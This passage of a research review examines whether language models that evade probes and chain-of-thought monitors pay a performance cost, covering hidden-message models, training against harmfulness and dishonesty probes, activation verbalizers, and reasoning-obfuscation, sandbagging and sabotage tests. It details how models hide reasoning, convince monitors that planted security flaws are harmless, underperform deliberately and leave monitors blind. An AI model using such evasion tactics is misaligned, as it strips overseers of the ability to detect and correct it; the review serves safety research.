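The study doesn't establish collateral sensitivity, though, because it doesn't report how well probes read the secret under restricted prompts in the models that hid messages but had not yet learned to evade. Those models may also become easier to read when the wording is fixed, as the base models did when the whole prompt was fixed. If they were just as readable as the evading models, evasion would not have created a new weakness.

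It is also uncertain how general the effect is. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Impaired Membrane Energetics Underlies Collateral Sensitivity to Amphenicols During Meropenem Resistance Evolution*, found the same collateral sensitivity in six separately evolved lines of *E. coli* from two genetic backgrounds. They note that such effects can depend on both the genetic background and how the bacteria become resistant. The five language models differ somewhat in background, but they all learned to evade through the same kind of training, and a model that learned in another way might not rely on wording at all.

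### What the theorems assume

The theorems are mathematically sound, but they describe an idealised model in which R is statistically identical to its counterpart in the base model for the same content. The real models only had to keep at least one layer's score within the normal range, so they could have retained some directly readable information about the secret. If a model did, the theorems do not imply that all the information about the secret is in the combination.

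Separating R from N is also a simplification. A real probe reads the full activations, including whatever they contain about the wording. In the two-bit example, a neural network given both R and N could easily learn to combine them, so the theorem doesn't explain why the neural network failed in the experiment. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough detector could recover the secret even from a perfect evader, but suggest that it would need many more examples, which is plausible if the model combines many bits at once. The success of the largest networks on Phi-4 is consistent with this.

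Two other assumptions behind the theorems look doubtful in practice. The first is that any trace of the secret in the base model's R is negligible, but probes found a substantial trace when the whole prompt was fixed. The second is that the activations fully determine the answer, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. That randomness could provide variation that a developer can't remove by restricting the prompt.

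The researchers did not measure how many bits of variation their template left, so the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't test the formula.

A simpler explanation would also predict that restricting the prompts improves detection. The evading models might still represent the secret in a fixed direction, but so weakly that variation in wording obscures it. Suppose the secret changes an activation by +1 or −1 and the wording adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the secret and the activation is then about 0.20. If restricting the prompts reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, the correlation rises to about 0.89, which would restore detection without any synergy.

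Fitting a probe on one template and testing it on another could help separate the explanations. The probe should still work if the signal is weak but has a fixed direction. It should often fail if the model combines the secret with the wording, just as a probe fitted only to questions gives the wrong answer for every command in the two-bit example. The study doesn't report this comparison.

The paper also doesn't report training any model to evade probes under restricted prompts. The researchers used these prompts only to evaluate the finished models, so the result shows a weakness that training had never pushed the models to remove. If its assumptions hold, the theorem on restricted wording suggests that a model that adapted to these prompts would have to leak less of the secret or leave some of it readable. The model might instead use variation that the template doesn't restrict, or stop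 sending messages when it sees such prompts. A developer without the key couldn't easily tell whether it had stopped. A stronger test would train models to evade probes under some templates and then examine them with templates they had never seen.

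## What a newly trained probe finds after training against an old one

Some researchers use a probe's score to improve a model's behavior, for example by training the model until a harmfulness probe stops firing. The probe also stops firing if the model learns to evade it, so they usually then train a new probe on the resulting model to check whether it still detects the concept.

This test is older than today's chatbots. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to judge tweets while hiding the author's race, gender or age from a classifier that read the networks' activations. By the end of training, that classifier was right about 50% of the time, which is chance level. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same activations, did better:

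| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary network | New classifier, hiding network | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

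The training removed some of the information, but the classifier used during training made it look as if all of it was gone. Three of the four networks also scored 2 to 3 points lower on their task. With 10,000 test tweets, that drop is too large to be sampling error alone, though two ordinary training runs might differ by as much.

### Frozen, continually retrained and restarted probes

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applies the test to language models that had lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests or never had one. It compares three ways to handle the probe during training. A frozen probe never changes. The researchers keep adjusting the weights of a continually retrained probe to fit the model's current activations. They discard the weights of a restarted probe and fit a new one after every update to the model.

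Models trained against a frozen probe evaded it and still gave mostly harmful answers. The other two methods substantially reduced harmful answers but made the models modestly less useful. After training, a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives detailed figures for the same three methods. The table shows its results for a single linear probe on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B without refusals. The harm score is the StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, for answers to 40 harmful requests. Usefulness is the average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

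| Probe used in training | Harm score, Mistral | Harm score, Llama | Usefulness, Mistral | Usefulness, Llama | Fresh-probe AUROC, Mistral | Fresh-probe AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 47% | 56% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 48% | 55% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continually retrained | 0.06 | 0.22 | 45% | 54% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Restarted | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

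From each training run, the researchers picked the least harmful version among those that kept at least 95% of the original usefulness, so the usefulness columns could hardly have shown a large loss. The table shows that good versions existed, but it doesn't show that the training generally preserves usefulness.

The last two columns barely change. A newly trained probe detects harmfulness equally well in the Llama model that scores 0.53 for harm and in the one that scores 0.10, so a developer can only tell from the models' answers which one evaded the old probe and which one improved.

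This makes sense because the researchers trained and tested the fresh probe on existing harmful and harmless answers, which each model only had to read. Even a model that behaves well needs to represent the difference between the two, if only to recognise which requests to avoid.

"Readable" is also a fairly loose standard here. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 would mean a recall of only about 30% at 1% false positives. Small drops in AUROC can also mean large drops in recall. When Mistral was trained against a detector with 16 boundaries instead of one, the fresh-probe AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on one of four datasets. On the same assumption, recall at 1% false positives would fall from about 63% to 33%. The test used only 100 texts of each kind, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

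### How activations cross a fixed boundary

The frozen probe failed because the activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together, like the scores in the earlier example of texts about physics. In the sketch below, each probe flags whatever lies to the right of its boundary:

```
                   lower scores  ------------->  higher scores

Before training                         harmless      OLD       harmful
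After training     harmless                harmful    OLD
Fresh probe        harmless      NEW       harmful
```

The groups remain separated, so a newly trained probe only has to learn a new boundary between them. The researchers' plots for Llama show this over the first five steps of training.

A developer could notice this kind of evasion without any examples of it, because the old probe's scores also fall on harmless text. Lowering the threshold until the probe again flagged 1% of harmless texts would recover most of its recall. This wouldn't have worked on the model that Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained, because its scores fell only in particular conversations and changed little in ordinary ones.

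AUROC doesn't change under such a shift, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts. The old probe in the sketch would keep the same AUROC while its recall at the old threshold fell to zero. A high AUROC for an old probe is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't evaded it.

When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90° from where it began. Moving the old probe's threshold does not help after a turn that large, because the old probe measures something almost unrelated to harmfulness. A turn is not in itself a sign of evasion. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples, with no probe involved, turned models' harmfulness directions by 54° on average.

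### Whether the behaviour had really improved

The less harmful models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments.

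Anyone reading these broken answers could see that the model had changed. The low harm scores are also less reassuring, because the grader gives a broken answer a low score whether or not the model has become more inclined to avoid harm.

Further training brought the harmful answers back. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the improved Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content, one model's harm score rose from 0.08 to 0.91 and another's from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3, with its usual safety training, stayed at about 0.1. The improved models had therefore kept the ability to give harmful answers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode the small change that had made the models safer.

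The results on honesty look better. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against continually retrained dishonesty probes, then tested it on 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes. With a single linear probe per layer, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63%, and the answers stayed coherent. These figures probably overstate the gain a little, because the researchers used MASK scores to choose which version of the model to report.

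A newly trained dishonesty probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on lies like those in its training data, where the model had been told to deceive. On MASK its AUROC was only 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the original model. Training against the old probe had hardly affected how well a new one could detect dishonesty, but a probe trained on instructed lies was never good at recognising the kind that MASK tests. A developer who looked only at the 0.99 would greatly overestimate how well the probe detects lies.

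### Which kind of training kept toxicity readable

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two kinds of training on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. In preference training, the model learned to favour the less toxic of two of its own responses, according to either a text classifier or a set of probes. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate toxic comments while probes were meant to limit how toxic it became. Before training, 22–23% of the model's responses were toxic.

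| Training | Source of the toxicity score | Toxic responses after training | Old-probe AUROC | Fresh-probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| Preference | One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preference | Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised | None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Supervised | One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised | Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

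Preference training with probes kept toxicity much more readable than with the text classifier, by 0.16 with one probe and 0.22 with ten. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training against a probe always taught a model to evade it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from probe scores encourages the model to keep the difference that the probe measures. In supervised fine-tuning, using probes instead of the classifier made no clear difference.

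The low figure of 0.770 may have another explanation. The same text classifier that guided the training also decided which responses counted as toxic in the test. Training against it may have removed the blatant cases and left mostly borderline ones, which would be hard for any probe to separate from non-toxic responses. Testing all the finished models on one fixed set of toxic texts would show whether their activations had become less informative.

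The figures are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. They infer from the old probes' high AUROC after preference training that the model hadn't evaded them. The drop in toxic responses supports this, but the AUROC doesn't, because it would also have stayed high if all the scores had fallen together. They suspect something like this happened in supervised fine-tuning, where lowering the threshold might restore most of the old probe's accuracy.

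Nor could they tell whether the toxic reasoning had gone, or whether the model still represented toxicity as before and merely wrote more politely.

### Gone, moved or no longer acted on

When an old probe stops firing, a developer has at least four explanations to choose from:

| What happened | Fresh probe | Monitored behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The concept moved and the model evades the old probe | Finds the concept | Continues |
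| The model kept the concept but stopped acting on it | Finds the concept | Stops |
| The concept is gone | Finds nothing | May stop or continue |
| The concept is stored in a form that this kind of probe can't read | Finds nothing | Continues |

The Llama model trained against a frozen probe belongs in the first row, and those trained against updated probes mostly belong in the second. The message-hiding models that Westphal and colleagues studied fit the last row, at least on varied prompts.

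The outcome in the third row is probably rare for concepts such as harm or deception, because a model without them would struggle to summarise a crime novel. Losing a concept also wouldn't necessarily make a model behave well. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones might answer them all.

A newly trained probe distinguishes the first two rows from the last two, but a developer has to look at the model's behavior to distinguish the first row from the second. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* shows that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests complied with them even though their internal representation of those requests as harmful barely changed.

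### Translating activations into words

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool without this limit. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but nothing guarantees that it is true.

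An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 used a verbalizer as a detector. Its author fine-tuned four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a guessing game, each giving hints about a different secret word without writing it. Each model then responded to 24 prompts, and the author checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations contained the secret word.

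| Model | Descriptions naming the secret word | Game behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the game | Almost none | – |
| Trained on the game, word "cloud" | About 60% | 88–100% for all four words |
| Trained on the game, words "gold", "ship" and "smile" | About 40% | 88–100% for all four words |
| Also trained to hide the word | Very few in the most successful runs | About 75% in the better runs |

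The verbalizer usually had a fair chance of naming the word before the extra training and mostly lost it afterwards. The models also became worse at the game, which could be an obfuscation tax. But the author raises the possibility that some of them had partly forgotten the game, leaving less of a secret to find, and treats the work as preliminary.

The samples are also small. If each of the 24 prompts counts as one independent test, a true rate of 40% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 20% to 60%. Only the exact word counted as a hit, so "a precious yellow metal" would have been scored as a miss for "gold".

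In a second test, the same author directly altered single activations on questions about whether a model would choose to seek wealth. The share of the verbalizer's descriptions that gave the opposite of the model's choice rose from 26.5% to 81.4%, while the model's own answer stayed the same in 99.6% of cases. This shows that the descriptions can be badly wrong without any visible change in behaviour, but not that a model would learn to cause such errors itself. One reader of the post suspected that the activation came from so late in the answer that changing it could no longer affect the choice.

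The high error rate before any tampering is itself a problem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* advises against treating a plausible description as a true account of the computation, or an implausible one as a lie. A verbalizer might still be useful for suggesting a concept nobody thought to look for, which a developer could then check with a probe.

### Reading another layer

The verbalizer read activations only at layer 20. If a model gives good hints about a secret word, something in its computation must still depend on that word, so reading another layer might have revealed the word.

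One example is a small artificial network whose task required it to use a certain number in its later layers, but whose training discouraged it from making that number readable to a probe at an early layer. A linear probe at the early layer had an AUROC of 0.62, not far above chance. Probes at late layers could read the number almost perfectly, because the network had to put the information back into a usable form to do its task.

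Language models are far more complicated, and they may not need to put a concept into a form that a linear probe can read. Still, the example suggests training fresh probes at every layer. In the harmfulness-probe experiments, which used layer 19 for training, harmfulness stayed readable at nearly all layers, though some later layers became harder to read after training with restarted probes. The fresh-probe figures in the earlier table come from the best layer for each model, so they would not show a loss confined to a few layers.

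### What a fresh probe can prove

If a new probe beats chance on texts it hasn't seen, the activations contain information that separates the two groups of texts. A failure proves much less, because a probe of a different kind, on a different layer or with more training examples might have succeeded. Many models that learned to evade older probes have also evaded those trained afterwards, unless the new probes were trained on examples of the evasion.

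A newly trained probe can succeed without detecting deception. Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on lies about company accounts and honest answers about cooking. The probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the text is about accounting. If so, its success on a model that evades an older probe would show only that the model still represents accounting.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. In a standard test, the median AUROC over six models was 0.99. The researchers then compared each attack with the same conversation without the planted instruction, and the figure fell to 0.87. Much of the probes' apparent success had come from recognising the kind of conversation. When the researchers added such clean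 versions to the training data, the figure reached 0.98 on the harder comparison.

The same thing may have happened in the harmfulness experiments. One of the improved models answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, and a newly trained probe run on that recipe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the probe might just be reacting to a word that often appears in harmful texts, in which case a developer could learn little from its scores about what the model intends to do.

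Elazar and Goldberg had already guarded against this in 2018. In some of their training data, 80% of the positive tweets came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, so a classifier could have guessed an author's gender quite well from sentiment alone. They therefore trained and tested their new classifiers on balanced data, where sentiment did not predict gender. The equivalent for deception would be to pair an honest answer with a lie, keeping the question and instructions the same and the wording similar. If a new probe could still tell them apart, that would be much better evidence that the model represents the deception itself.

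## Hiding reasoning on tasks that require reasoning

The probe experiments looked for a cost of evasion in a model's activations and answers. Evading a chain-of-thought monitor should also have a cost when a model can't do a harmful task without writing out its steps. The monitor can read those steps, which should expose the model unless it leaves them out and fails the task. Several groups found roughly this in 2025. By late 2026, the newest models could do much more without writing anything down and could control what they wrote far better, so the argument now covers fewer tasks.

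### Three premises

A language model's layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence before it writes something. For a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The argument that hiding reasoning must be costly has three premises:

- The task is too hard for the model without written steps.
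- The steps it has to write reveal what it is aiming at.
- It can't disguise those steps and still use them.

If all three hold, a model that hides its reasoning pays an obfuscation tax, as the model writing SQL did.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that only tends to. A tendency is a weaker safeguard for developers because later training could remove it without making the model worse at its tasks. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether a task needs reasoning, usually by comparing the model's normal success rate with its success rate when it must answer immediately.

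### Evidence from 2025

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this check in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). In one experiment, a model had to answer hard science questions while making its reasoning appear to be about a different science. They used 59 GPQA questions on which reasoning greatly improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. A monitor then judged whether the reasoning still contained the hidden subject. Neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could evade the monitor without a significant loss of accuracy.

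METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this experiment in August 2025 with two Claude models and GPT-4o. Again, none could evade even a weaker monitor without losing a lot of accuracy. The monitors were far from perfect, with AUROCs of 0.943 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.822 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, recall at 1% false positives would be about 46% and 15%. Some false alarms occurred because the sciences overlap. For example, one monitor classified a biologist's remark about fixing agents as chemistry.

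METR also checked less strictly whether its questions required reasoning. It selected 152 questions by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy with and without reasoning, but it tried only one prompt for immediate answers, while Google DeepMind took the best result from 20 prompts. Some of METR's questions may therefore not have needed reasoning, especially for the other two models.

METR found that monitors caught the Claude models almost every time when the models' separate reasoning mode was on. The models began by stating that they planned to disguise their reasoning. They tended to disclose this plan but did not need to, and METR warns that models with subtler goals might not disclose theirs.

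In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested agents on more realistic tasks from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments where a model does a legitimate job, such as making payments requested by email, while secretly pursuing a harmful goal. They chose three pairs of tasks where reasoning significantly improved success at the harmful one, ran 150 trials per condition, and set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless runs.

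The last column below is the share of all attempts that succeeded without the monitor noticing, calculated as success × (1 − detection).

| Model | Pressure to hide | Harmful task succeeded | Monitor caught successful attempts | Succeeded unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No | 60.0% | About 96% | About 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | 20.7% | About 10% | About 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 44.7% | 86–88% | About 6% |

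Without pressure, Sonnet 4 succeeded 76.7% of the time, so both models became much worse at the harmful task. Zolkowski and colleagues find this encouraging, since each model either remained easy to catch or lost much of its ability to do harm. But Sonnet 3.7 succeeded unnoticed about eight times as often as before, even though its overall success rate fell by two-thirds. A drop in performance like this protects a developer only if it outweighs what the model gains from evasion.

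It is also unclear why success at the harmful task fell. Success at the legitimate tasks fell much less, so a general decline in ability doesn't fully explain the drop. But the models may have attempted the harmful task less often, rather than failing at it for lack of reasoning. The researchers also selected tasks on which reasoning helped, not tasks that required it, so some of the unnoticed successes may not have needed any reasoning.

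Anthropic put a model under stronger pressure in *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, which appeared on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to solve programming problems while inserting a hidden security flaw. It could learn to evade a monitor that read only its reasoning or one that read only its code. When it faced both, however, reasoning no longer helped it insert flaws unless the reasoning monitor caught it. (The pressure came from reward training, the subject of the next section.)

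When only the reasoning monitor was used, the model did not hide an obvious flaw but convinced the monitor that it was harmless. This is a reason to doubt that written steps reveal the model's aim, since a monitor can read every step and still reach the wrong verdict. The tactic did not work on the second monitor because that monitor judged the code without seeing the model's explanation.

### Control over what the model writes

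Early work in 2026 supported the premise that models can't disguise their steps. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a benchmark that asks a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". Larger models had more control, but control decreased with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and harder problems. Models that knew about a monitor did only slightly better. The paper expresses cautious optimism but notes that the cause of this lack of control isn't well understood, so there was no strong reason to expect it to last.

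It didn't last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, includes results on the same benchmark. Because long reasoning is harder to control, the fairest comparison is between pieces of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compliance was:

| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

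Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the increase.

Greater control may also remove an easily detected sign of evasion. When Zolkowski and colleagues gave models harmless instructions about the format of their reasoning, most model families repeated those instructions in 25–45% of runs. A monitor could look for this repetition without understanding the task. In an example that OpenAI published, much of GPT-5.5's reasoning was about whether to follow an instruction, while Astra followed it without comment. All three of OpenAI's models answered the question correctly, so following the instruction did not visibly hurt Astra's performance,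 but this was only one fairly easy question.

A model that can follow a rule about the style of its reasoning can't necessarily hide a plan. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested whether more control over reasoning makes models better at hiding plans. They trained two open models to control their reasoning, using data that contained no examples of evasion. The models then did hidden side tasks alongside their main ones while a monitor read their reasoning.

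Their main measure, which *Monitoring Monitorability* also uses, is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Yong and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, so dividing a score by 0.95 gives a rough idea of recall:

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Monitorability score | Approximate recall |
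|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 99% |
| More control, no request to hide | 0.68 | 72% |
| More control, asked to hide | 0.22 | 23% |

The middle row is the most worrying because this version often completed the side task without mentioning it, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. The gap remained between pieces of reasoning of similar length, so it wasn't only because this version wrote less. Giving the monitor more time to think barely helped, raising the score from 0.53 to 0.56 in one comparison.

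The obfuscation tax was also small on the side tasks. On one set of coding tasks, all versions succeeded 95–97% of the time, whether or not the researchers asked them to hide. On another, the model with more control succeeded 32% of the time without a request to hide, compared with 35% for the original. But many of these tasks were simple enough that the model may never have needed to write out its steps.

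Hidden tasks were harder to conceal when they required reasoning. When the hidden task was a physics question that the model could sometimes answer immediately, and the model wasn't asked to hide it, its monitorability was 0.16 lower than the original model's. The gap was 0.07 on questions that seemed to require reasoning. When the hidden task was a difficult programming problem, monitorability stayed high even when the model was asked to conceal it. The results are therefore mostly evidence against a tendency to disclose, and they leave the argument from necessity largely intact.

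Yong and colleagues classed a physics question as requiring reasoning if the model failed it in all 20 immediate attempts. This check was reasonable but imperfect, because a question the model could answer immediately 10% of the time would still have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being classed as requiring reasoning. A few such questions may account for part of the remaining gap.

### The trade-off with capability

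Yong and colleagues also measured what greater control cost in ordinary reasoning. They scored control on CoT-Control and mathematical ability on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems:

| Training | Control instructions followed | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 21.85% | 1.33% |
| After a search for better training settings | 23.24% | 43.33% |

In the first attempt, the model gained control but lost most of its mathematical ability. Better training settings recovered much of the accuracy and slightly increased control, so most of the apparent loss came from poor training. The loss on SQL may have the same cause.

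Yong and colleagues acknowledge that some loss remained. But like the benchmarks in the probe experiments, these problems didn't require the model to hide anything, so they measure only the side effects of gaining control.

Control can also help a developer. When the researchers asked the model to disclose its hidden task or anything that had influenced its answer, monitorability rose substantially, and in one test it exceeded the original model's level. They caution that this isn't a reliable defence against an adversarial model, which could ignore the request or only partly comply.

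### Necessary reasoning that leaves something out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, challenge the premise that necessary steps reveal what a monitor is looking for. A model may need to write steps to reach its answer, but not to take account of one particular influence on it. They distinguish four cases, shown here with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that checks whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis:

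| What the model needs written steps for | Example | Monitoring results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It could make the diagnosis immediately | Many known failures |
| The answer | It works through the laboratory values, then takes sex into account without writing anything | Failures found |
| The influence as well | Sex slightly tilts many of the written steps | Failures found |
| A sustained stretch of steps about the influence | It has to work out at length what the patient's sex implies | Near-perfect detection, probably including the work by Emmons and colleagues |

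The researchers tested this on real thyroid cases with 22 pieces of information each. The main model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, had to choose among 10 diagnoses. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model would give the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without it. They then deleted one fact from the case and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If p₁ is its accuracy with the fact and p₀ its accuracy without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

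minimum share influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 40% when the patient's sex is missing, sex influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If the reasoning presents sex as a factor in only 2% of those answers, it omits this influence in at least 90% of the cases where sex mattered.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a note about a query over thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either one as a factor. The researchers used another language model to label the reasoning, and its labels agreed with their own at least 93% of the time.

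The researchers tested whether the model had worked out the rest of the case in writing and considered the patient's sex only at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and then supplied the sex. Adding the information this late produced only about 7% of its full effect for the patient's sex, and about 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, although the reasoning didn't show it.

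These models weren't trying to hide anything, and the omission didn't lead to wrong answers, since the analysis included only correct ones. The finding matters most for subtle bias. A model that slightly favours one supplier throughout a long comparison might never have to write down why. Stealing a company's data over many stages would probably take a sustained series of steps devoted to the theft, and Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in such cases. They haven't tested this, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

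### Tasks that no longer need written steps

Whether a task needs written reasoning depends on the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write any steps, and measured each problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra reached the same rate on problems that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result.

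That is about three doublings between two models from the same company. Yong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of roughly one doubling a year. If a developer relied on a monitor because a harmful task required several minutes' worth of written mathematics from Sol, she couldn't assume that Astra would need to write anything. She would have to repeat the necessity check for every new model.

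Changes in architecture could let models do more reasoning without writing it out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more sequential computation before writing a token. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They didn't claim that looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

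### What evasion cost GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pressed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal useful reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The overview gives no figure for any loss of performance.

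The system card describes a test that comes closer to measuring whether evasion hurts performance. OpenAI gave each model a software task and a secret mathematics problem, whose answer the model had to hide in its code. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so they almost certainly required written reasoning. Neither model could both solve them and evade the monitor. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when it didn't have to hide its work. Astra solved those problems, but the monitor caught it every time.

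Both outcomes fit the argument from necessity, but they would look quite different to a developer. Sol succeeded less often, which is hard to notice without a baseline, while Astra was exposed. OpenAI doesn't report whether Astra also solved fewer problems than it would have if it had reasoned openly, so its obfuscation tax is still unknown.

Detection was easier in this test because the monitor was checking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in reasoning about software. Planning how to weaken a security check would look much more like the legitimate work around it. The result is good evidence that Astra can't make long reasoning disappear, but weaker evidence that a monitor would recognise a harmful plan.

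Deliberate underperformance needs much less reasoning, since a model that knows the right answer can choose another. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor of their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. It is unclear how an obfuscation tax would show up here, because the models were trying to do badly.

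The sabotage tests fit the same pattern. Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than Sol did, especially when OpenAI supplied step-by-step guidance or limited how much the model reasoned. Guidance leaves less for the model to work out in writing. When Astra reasoned more, it was more likely to give away its hidden task, at least in a test where it had to escape a restricted computing environment.

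### Missing reasoning as a signature

Astra's evasion sometimes left a visible trace. When OpenAI instructed the model to attack a decoy system, a reasoning monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added only that a monitor was reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less of it, and the monitor's recall fell. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest effort settings.

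A developer could look for hidden reasoning without reading activations, for example by flagging any sequence of consequential actions with little or no reasoning before it. But Astra often writes very short or empty reasoning in ordinary use too, and OpenAI attributes most of the model's lower monitorability to this. The check would be useful only if such gaps were much rarer in harmless work of the same kind, and OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for it.

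A monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught every successful attack on the decoy. In the sabotage tests, a monitor with access to reasoning and actions caught almost all of the sabotage, though OpenAI tuned it to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. These monitors worked because the actions were incriminating. They would help less with deliberate underperformance, where a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

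One comparison resembles collateral sensitivity, in which resistance to one drug increases vulnerability to another. In OpenAI tests that put no pressure on the models to evade monitoring, monitors that read only reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that read only actions did better. In one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra concealed them less skilfully. However, Sol isn't a matched version of Astra, and OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to monitors misjudging Sol.

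## Models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor, read from their activations

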